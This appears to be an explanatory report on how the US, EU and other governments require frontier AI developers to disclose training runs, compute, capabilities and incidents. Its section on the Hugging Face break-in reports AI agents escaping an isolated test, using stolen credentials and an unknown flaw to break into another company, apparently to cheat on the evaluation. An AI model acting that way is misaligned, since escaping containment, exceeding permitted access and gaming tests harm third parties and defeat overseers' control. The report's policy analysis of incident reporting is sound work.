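# How states respond to mandatory disclosure of frontier AI training runs and capabilities

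## What would be disclosed, and to whom?

Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI development is a legal duty on AI companies to report what they are training and what the resulting models can do. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and its developer knows far more about it than any government does. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for narrowing that gap: reports inform the people who must deal with the risks, push developers to be more careful, and give policymakers the information they need to write sensible rules. The paper cites early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models, as an example of regulators being caught off guard.

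Domestic reporting is a developer's duty to inform its own government or a regulator with authority over it. In interstate disclosure, one government gives information to another or to an international body. A state can readily demand information from its developers yet refuse to share the same information abroad.

### How large is a training run?

A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, either from data or by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). The most important parameters are the weights, and anyone who has them has the model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between a network's neurons, and so determine how it turns an input into an output.

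The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Frontier runs need so many that people write the totals in powers of ten, such as 1e26 FLOP, which means 10^26 operations. A FLOP count measures the total computation in a run and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that connects them:

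C = N × L × H × U

C is the total computation, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1e26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP a second. (The Commission uses 9.89e14 for Nvidia's H100.) Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, each chip performs 4e14 operations a second, so the run needs 1e26 ÷ 4e14 = 2.5e11 chip-seconds. That would take one chip about 8,000 years, 30,000 chips about 96 days, and 100,000 chips about 29 days.

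A second way to estimate the total uses the model's design instead of the hardware. For some large language models of the standard "dense" type, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters reaches 1e26 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Very little of this goes into the notification. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer should give the total in FLOP to two significant figures, which for our imaginary developer would be "1.0 × 10^26", and describe how it estimated that figure. The guidelines do not list the number of chips, their location or the dates of the run among the notification's contents. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so the true figure might be anywhere from 0.7 × 10^26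 to 1.3 × 10^26.

Disclosure rules must also define which computation counts toward the total. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. The developer may leave out safety testing, failed experiments that contribute only to staff knowledge, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which it distils a smaller one. The last exclusion is a large one, because much of a distilled model's ability can come from computation that its own declaration omits.

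### Thresholds and evaluations

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The best-known thresholds are 1e25 FLOP, in the EU, and 1e26 FLOP, in a 2023 US executive order that a later president revoked. The example run would pass the EU threshold on its tenth day. CSIS counted three models above 1e26 FLOP and around fifteen between the two thresholds as of May 2026, using estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI rather than declarations by the developers.

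Training computation is a useful trigger for disclosure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, but it is only loosely related to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and training computation as a worse one, useful mainly because it is easy to measure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as a way to pre-select models for closer attention.

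A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. These evaluations address governments' concerns more directly than details of the training run do, but nobody can carry them out until the model exists.

Some thresholds apply to equipment. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes limits on a training run from limits on possessing a computing cluster, which its owner may use to train models or to serve customers. A test that requires both can leave gaps. One provision of the 2023 order, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies. Its interim test required both a run above 1e26 operations and a cluster with a peak of 1e20 operations a second. The 30,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of 3e19 operations a second, less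 than a third of that, so a customer could have used them to train a model well above 1e26 operations without meeting the test, though training would have taken longer.

### From chips to weights

Governments could ask for much more than the size of a training run. The table lists the main kinds of information, roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Information | What the recipient learns | Main danger if it spreads |
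|---|---|---|
| Ownership of chips | Total computing capacity of a company or country | Rivals can estimate its strength |
| Location of data centres | Where that capacity stands | Spies and attackers know where to go |
| Start and size of a run | When a new model may arrive, and how large the effort is | Rivals can time their own plans |
| Results of evaluations | What the model can do, and where it is dangerous | Others learn which abilities to pursue or misuse |
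| Incidents | How a model or its security failed | Thieves learn of weaknesses |
| Training methods | How the developer got its results | Rivals catch up at lower cost |
| Model weights | The model itself | Anyone with enough chips can run it |

The order is only rough, because detail and timing matter as much as the category. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by whether the British and American AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) should share it with their counterparts abroad. She would share the lowest tier by default, including evaluation standards and definitions of an incident. Results of pre-release tests fall in the middle tier if the institutes share them after the model's release, and in the top tier if they share them earlier. She also puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies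 in the top tier, with weights and algorithmic secrets, because a detailed account of one attack can help other attackers. These tiers reflect one researcher's view of what would be prudent, not what the institutes actually do.

Large data centres are hard to hide, but an official list of sites and their capacities is more useful to an adversary than scattered sightings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff": basic facts about location or computing capacity may reveal other strategically valuable information.

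Evaluation results can be state secrets as well as commercial ones. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The US government may therefore not want to show other governments even the test that decides which models the order covers.

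For the model weights, at the bottom of the table, a duty to report information about them differs from a duty to hand them over. Executive Order 14110, as Kolt and colleagues quote it, called for information on "the ownership and possession of the model weights", that is, on who has them.

### Four recipients

Developers and states most readily accept disclosure to the developer's own government, which can compel the report and has its own reasons to keep the contents from foreign competitors. Kolt and colleagues would give details of current and upcoming training runs (architecture, computation, data, training techniques) only to government, because they are commercially sensitive. Information on risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports themselves. The two classes are hard to separate, as they concede, since a technique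 for making a model follow instructions, for example, is both a safety measure and a trade secret.

The public receives less detail. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including American state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary commitments by companies, and found that the measures they shared included publishing a safety framework, often in redacted form. A safety framework describes a company's procedures for assessing and reducing risk, but it need not mention any particular training run.

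The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so an American or Chinese developer may have to notify the European Commission to sell there. This is still domestic reporting, since the Commission has authority over the seller and the developer's home government has disclosed nothing. The cloud provision of the 2023 American order took a similar approach. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report a foreign customer's identity and the existence of its training run, which would have informed the US government about foreign projects without its having to ask any foreign state.

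The incentives change when the recipient is a foreign government in its own right. Suppose the example run began last week. The home government can use that fact to prepare tests and guard the site. A rival that also knows the number and type of chips can use the arithmetic above to estimate that the run will end in about three months, and from that judge how far behind it is and when to try to steal the result. If the rival misuses the information, the developer cannot seek a remedy in court. Thurnherr adds that companies that see their secrets go abroad may stop volunteering information at home, which matters most where the government cannot compel them to disclose it. She is writing about a network of mostly friendly institutes, and the reluctance would probably be greater between the United States and China.

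An international body might reduce the problem by collecting the same information from every member. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a scheme in which developers notify their host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies check for that notice before granting access to large-scale computing. A state that disclosed information would receive the same facts about others in return. It would also depend on the body's security, because a leak there would expose every member at once.

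### Before, during and after training

Before training, a developer can report only a plan. The Commission reasons that companies can estimate the total computing power for a large run before it begins because they allocate it in advance. They must notify within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with a similar notice and adding requirements as models become more capable, first a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear plants, and perhaps later a regulator's advance approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), which also proposes advance approval, would require applicants to specify the number of operations "with precision". The Commission's 30% margin of error seems more realistic for a plan.

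During a training run, the developer can save and test intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints, which makes early warning possible. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that developers tell trusted recipients about "precursory" capabilities, the components of more dangerous ones, as soon as they identify them and before release.

Governments have tended to focus on examining finished models just before public release. The US executive order of June 2026 asks for access up to 30 days before release, on a voluntary basis and with no licence required (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). A disclosure duty that begins at release would miss any earlier use inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out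 that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally for AI research, with little outside oversight. It calls for reports on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of those models too.

### Declaring and verifying

Everything described so far is a declaration, a formal statement by a developer or a state of what it owns or does. Verification is how others establish whether the statement is true and complete. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says plainly that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

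A declaration can be true but incomplete, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing are as claimed and checking that there are no undeclared ones. In the example, an inspector who confirms the 30,000 chips and the 96 days can calculate that the run used at most 2.5e26 FLOP, the figure for chips running at full speed throughout. To check the declared 1e26 FLOP, the inspector also needs the utilisation, which comes from the developer's own records unless someone else can measure it. Even a perfect check of this cluster would not reveal a second one in another province.

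A government can often tolerate some doubt about what its own companies disclose, because it can demand documents and punish lies. Between rival states, Baker and colleagues argue, such doubt may be enough to prevent an agreement, since a state that holds back while the other cheats is at a disadvantage. For any disclosure duty, the questions are therefore which governments have accepted it and to whom they owe it, why governments accepted or refused it, and whether anyone can check the declarations.

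## How has the United States responded?

The United States once required AI developers to tell the federal government about their large training runs. The requirement came from a presidential order and lasted less than fifteen months, ending the day the president's successor took office. Since then, the federal government has relied on developers to voluntarily give it access to models before release. Three states have passed narrower laws, but Congress had passed none of the competing federal bills by early December 2026.

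### The federal duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. An executive order can bind private companies only through a power that Congress has granted, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that law in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let presidents steer industry for national defence, and it also lets them collect information from companies.

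The order created two duties. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 1e26 operations had to report on the training, its security, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold for a cluster was 1e20 operations a second within a single data centre, the same rate as in the cloud provision. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would have fallen below it, though their owner would still have had to report a training run above 1e26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the training threshold was 1e23 operations, a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

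In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun compelling reports under the Defense Production Act. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Each quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any qualifying run or cluster under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected no more than fifteen companies to qualify. A 96-day run would normally have appeared in a company's report before it started, and no later federal proposal has come as close to giving the government advance notice of training.

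Many objections concerned the legal basis. Republican lawmakers and industry groups argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act for shortages and emergencies, and that a standing duty to report on commercial software went beyond that purpose. The bureau could respond that it had long surveyed defence-related industries under the same Act, although most of those surveys are single studies of a sector, while this one would have recurred every quarter with no end date. Critics also complained that the threshold was arbitrary, that the paperwork would slow American companies down, and that a government file on every large training run would be worth stealing. The paperwork complaint is hard to believe, because the rule would have applied to fifteen very rich companies. The worry about theft is more serious, for the reasons given in the previous section.

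The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order on the ground that it "hinders AI Innovation". Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce rule never took effect. This left the legal question open, so another president could try the same approach, though a successor could undo it just as quickly.

### Voluntary access under the 2026 order

The Trump administration spent its first year removing rules on AI developers. It then had a cyber security reason to look at their models. According to the law firm Steptoe, the main motive for a new order was that models had begun to find serious software flaws, many of which people had missed for years.

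Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, determines which models qualify.

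The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer may help choose. The 30 days end when those partners first receive the model, which can be well before the public does.

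Developers do not know what the classified test contains, so they cannot work out their position under the order in advance, as they could under a compute threshold. The order does not ask for the size of the training run, its dates or the number of chips. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to start assessing their models' cyber skills themselves and to consider which staff will need security clearances.

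Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress could still create one. The clause does not mention reporting duties, so a duty to notify the government of a training run would not contradict it. However, the order does not create such a duty.

Industry influenced the final text of the executive order. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He told reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which the signed order reduced to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security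 Executive Order* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether the 90-day review would have been compulsory. Steptoe cites reports that it would have been. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a voluntary request, which fits better with SiliconANGLE's report that the draft "called on" developers to submit their models. If the draft was voluntary, executives fought over the length of a review they could in theory have declined, perhaps because they doubted that declining would be easy.

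### How voluntary is it?

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes eight weeks that summer in which officials developed the process informally, without published criteria or timetables. During that period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted rollout. About 100 organisations had early access to models, and the government did not publish how it had chosen them.

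De Mooy, a policy consultant writing in an opinion article, thinks developers probably complied because resisting would have hurt them more. She does not show that either episode was a punishment for withholding a model. Still, the shutdown showed every developer negotiating over "voluntary" access that the government can switch off a company's main product under existing law.

Companies also have softer incentives to take part. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Steptoe mentions faster procurement and lighter scrutiny for those that take part. These incentives are not legal penalties, but they could matter as much as a fine to a company that sells to the government.

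The White House has said it will keep the framework itself secret. De Mooy accepts that the tests should be classified, but she points out that officials have for decades published the thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods secret. She suggests the same division for AI, which seems workable. A public statement that automated hacking triggers a review would reveal very little to a rival, and it would let a developer predict whether its next model is likely to qualify. She also writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, the public lost a source of information about models even as the government gained access.

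### The Accord and the Clayton task force

In late September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, as largely voluntary, though the accord left room for later regulation. Trump has called for "self-policing" by the industry.

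An auditor who reports to a company's management does not necessarily tell the government anything, so the Accord does little for disclosure as defined here. It also depends on every signatory keeping its commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the Accord but argued that even one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

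On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff (AP, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). In his announcement, Trump spoke of keeping America's lead and consulting companies, consumers and religious groups, but he did not mention any power for the task force to demand information from developers. Later that month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework to partly address this, under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

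### What the states require

California passed the first of the state laws after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. That bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and be able to shut down their models, and would have clarified their liability for harm. In 2025 Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control.

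California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 1e26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes their duties. The larger companies must publish a safety framework and, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a model. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general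 can seek them.

Developers do not have to announce a training run. Training above the threshold brings a company under the law, but it does not have to tell the state about a particular model until release, except through the quarterly summaries on internal use. The summaries are confidential, a late concession that a California Assembly analysis lists among the amendments. The others include a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and a change that counts some incidents only if they cause actual harm.

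The legislature's version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher than the final law. It required companies to report incidents that only had the potential for serious harm, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

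Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, a framework similar to California's. It was the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's legislators had dropped audits when they moved from SB 1047 to SB 53. An auditor can check whether a company's practices match what it has written, which is hardly possible for an emergency services office that receives a summary every three months.

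The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it found too onerous, but by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

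### The Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. The AI agents got onto the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information they could use to cheat on the evaluation.

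California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That is unsurprising given the law's wording. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Someone could argue that agents that escape their test environment and attack another company come close, but the officials evidently did not think so.

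Federal law was no better suited to the case. According to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA, companies have no general duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour if it has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cyber security incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors, and state data breach laws apply when certain personal information leaks. A company may therefore have no clear obligation to report alarming behaviour it sees in its own tests.

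Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is defending his own bill, but the claim is plausible because the bill would have counted a model's autonomous behaviour as a reportable incident if it raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. People could still have disputed whether this attack raised that risk enough to qualify.

The public learned of the attack anyway, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI then disclosed its part and notified authorities in the European Union. GovAI observes that recent incidents have generally become public through independent research, government evaluators, and announcements by AI companies and victims. It adds that voluntary investigations identified useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting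 to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious incidents. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner, since people cannot report an attack by an agent they cannot identify.

GovAI also suggests a trial of safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. This is in tension with the demand for larger fines, because heavy penalties give developers a reason not to look closely at possible incidents, and near misses are easy to overlook. Aviation has had the same problem, and many aviation regulators protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

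The break-in changed opinion quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. The listed changes included outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their safety frameworks, a "kill switch" and reports of a wider range of loss-of-control incidents. Some of these had been in the bill he vetoed.

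In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both laws are general and long predate SB 53. He also alleged that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. The lawsuit may reveal more about the break-in than SB 53 did, though only after the event and at great expense.

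### Mandatory duties against voluntary access

How broadly a law defines what developers must report has mattered at least as much as whether reporting is compulsory. California had a binding law in force, with fines, but the most notable AI incident of the year fell outside it. Most of what the public knows came from companies that chose to disclose. Companies can also influence what a law requires them to report while legislators are still writing it.

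Voluntary access under the 2026 order may also let the government run its own tests on a model, whereas California receives documents written by the developer. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. The approach relies on companies to design their own safeguards and on public bodies to check their claims. The report concedes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for such checks and make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were complying with state law.

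Voluntary access is weak because the government must keep the companies willing to take part. It gave up two-thirds of the proposed review period before the arrangement began. It cannot rely on seeing a model that a developer would prefer to hide, and it has no right to see models that a company does not release. The table compares what each instrument gives a government. The last column covers the FRONTIER Act, the most developed of the federal bills.

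| Information | 2023 order (revoked) | 2026 order | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or planned training runs | Yes, above 1e26 operations | Only if the developer raises it | No | No |
| Large computing clusters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Access to the model before release | No, only test results | Voluntary, up to 30 days | No | For licensed evaluators at the largest companies |
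| Risks from internal use | Not separately | No | Summary every three months | Summary every three months |
| Serious incidents | Not separately | No | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June 2026 called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They later split it into eleven bills, and the one on catastrophic risk became the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "Loss of control" of a model, even if no one is hurt. The *FRONTIER Act* would very probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Fines would run to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

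Large developers would also have to register before they could develop or operate a frontier model. They would have to provide only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, not what they are training, where or on how many chips, so registration would not give the government advance notice of a training run. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator with access to unredacted records and systems. The evaluator could learn of a run in progress and would report to the department at least every six months, so the government might find out about the run indirectly.

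The bill would let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models could fall outside the law until Congress acts.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the much more intrusive Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from releasing any model trained with more than 1e26 operations until the Department of Energy had tested it. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and even model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government would then hold, and have to protect, everything in the previous section's table of sensitive information.

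Other proposals concern control more than disclosure. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists a bill that would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to permanently ban superintelligence.

Whether federal rules should override state laws has been the hardest point to settle. Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By November Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and to add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).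 On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress about which ideas would reach a final law.

### What developers want

American developers have become more supportive of mandatory rules, but mostly of rules they helped to soften. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta cautiously welcomed it after Newsom signed it (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the lobbying group Chamber of Progress remained critical, partly because they expected the law to favour large companies or drive young ones elsewhere.

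Anthropic has gone furthest in public. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Trump's order should go further and require tests for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he published an outline for legislation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five main elements:

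- Companies would assess the risks of training and internal use as well as of release.
- Government bodies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests, with power to block unsafe models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- Safeguards would have to keep pace with capabilities, and the government could stop training or use if they did not.

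Amodei wants these rules to be a federal minimum that states could exceed. The outline would apply earlier in a model's development than the 2026 order, because an evaluator inside the company would see the model during training. It would also cover internal use. InfoCom reports that Anthropic already works with such evaluators and plans to try its own 14-day waiting period, which is far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law.

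Anthropic also revealed that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as intended). A rival could use a run's start date to plan, yet Anthropic volunteered it publicly. Companies' objections to disclosing such dates therefore look weaker, at least when the disclosure is approximate and made to their own government.

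Critics doubt that Anthropic will fight for its chief executive's proposals. In October the company circulated a draft bill among members of Congress that would require incident reports to the Commerce Department and regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic defended it as faithful to the policy framework the company had promoted since June, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

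Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agreed with many of the ideas in the November outline. However, Common Dreams (2026) reports that he argued the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted and did none of the things Amodei now recommended. The outline came after the draft, so it may reflect a real change of mind. As a fair test, Bullock proposed that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

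Others find the outline too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so case-by-case review could give official approval to risky development. This objection also applies to voluntary testing under the 2026 order.

### The election and the veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also report an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the new majority to be more willing to legislate when it takes over in January.

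The president is the main obstacle to legislation. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax", and said that the rules some industry leaders want would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Several Republicans favour stricter rules, but far fewer than an override would need.

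Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, thinks that mandatory incident reports to Congress are among the few measures that might win such a majority. He also suggests attaching provisions to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill.

Congress can obtain some information without passing a law, because its committees can call company staff to testify under oath. Wiblin would like staff to answer, among other things, which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now, and with how much compute. The Commerce Department would have asked for something close to this every quarter under the 2024 rule. A hearing is a poor substitute for a regular report, because the answers are out of date within months and a public hearing also informs every rival. Committees can reduce the risk of informing rivals by meeting in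 private, as one did in December when it questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

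## How have the European Union and other governments responded?

The European Union requires developers to tell a public authority about a large training run. The United States dropped a similar requirement in January 2025. South Korea has a weaker law with its own compute threshold. Japan, the United Kingdom and India rely mostly on developers' cooperation. Australia also had no frontier AI law in June 2026, when an AI agent got into files belonging to its public health insurance scheme.

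### The European duty, step by step

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models and puts heavier duties on those with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the classification rule, presumes that a model trained with more computation than that is among the most capable. The Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it, unlike American officials under the proposed FRONTIER Act.

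The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts when a developer estimates, before training, that it will pass the threshold. The developer in the earlier example therefore cannot wait until its run passes the threshold. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting compute during and after training, because later work on the model adds to the total.

A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. The Commission "strongly" advises it to include in its argument the number of parameters, the architecture, the training techniques and actual or forecast test results. So a developer may reveal far more by contesting the classification than by accepting it.

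Under *Article 52*, the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody has notified it of the model. It can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

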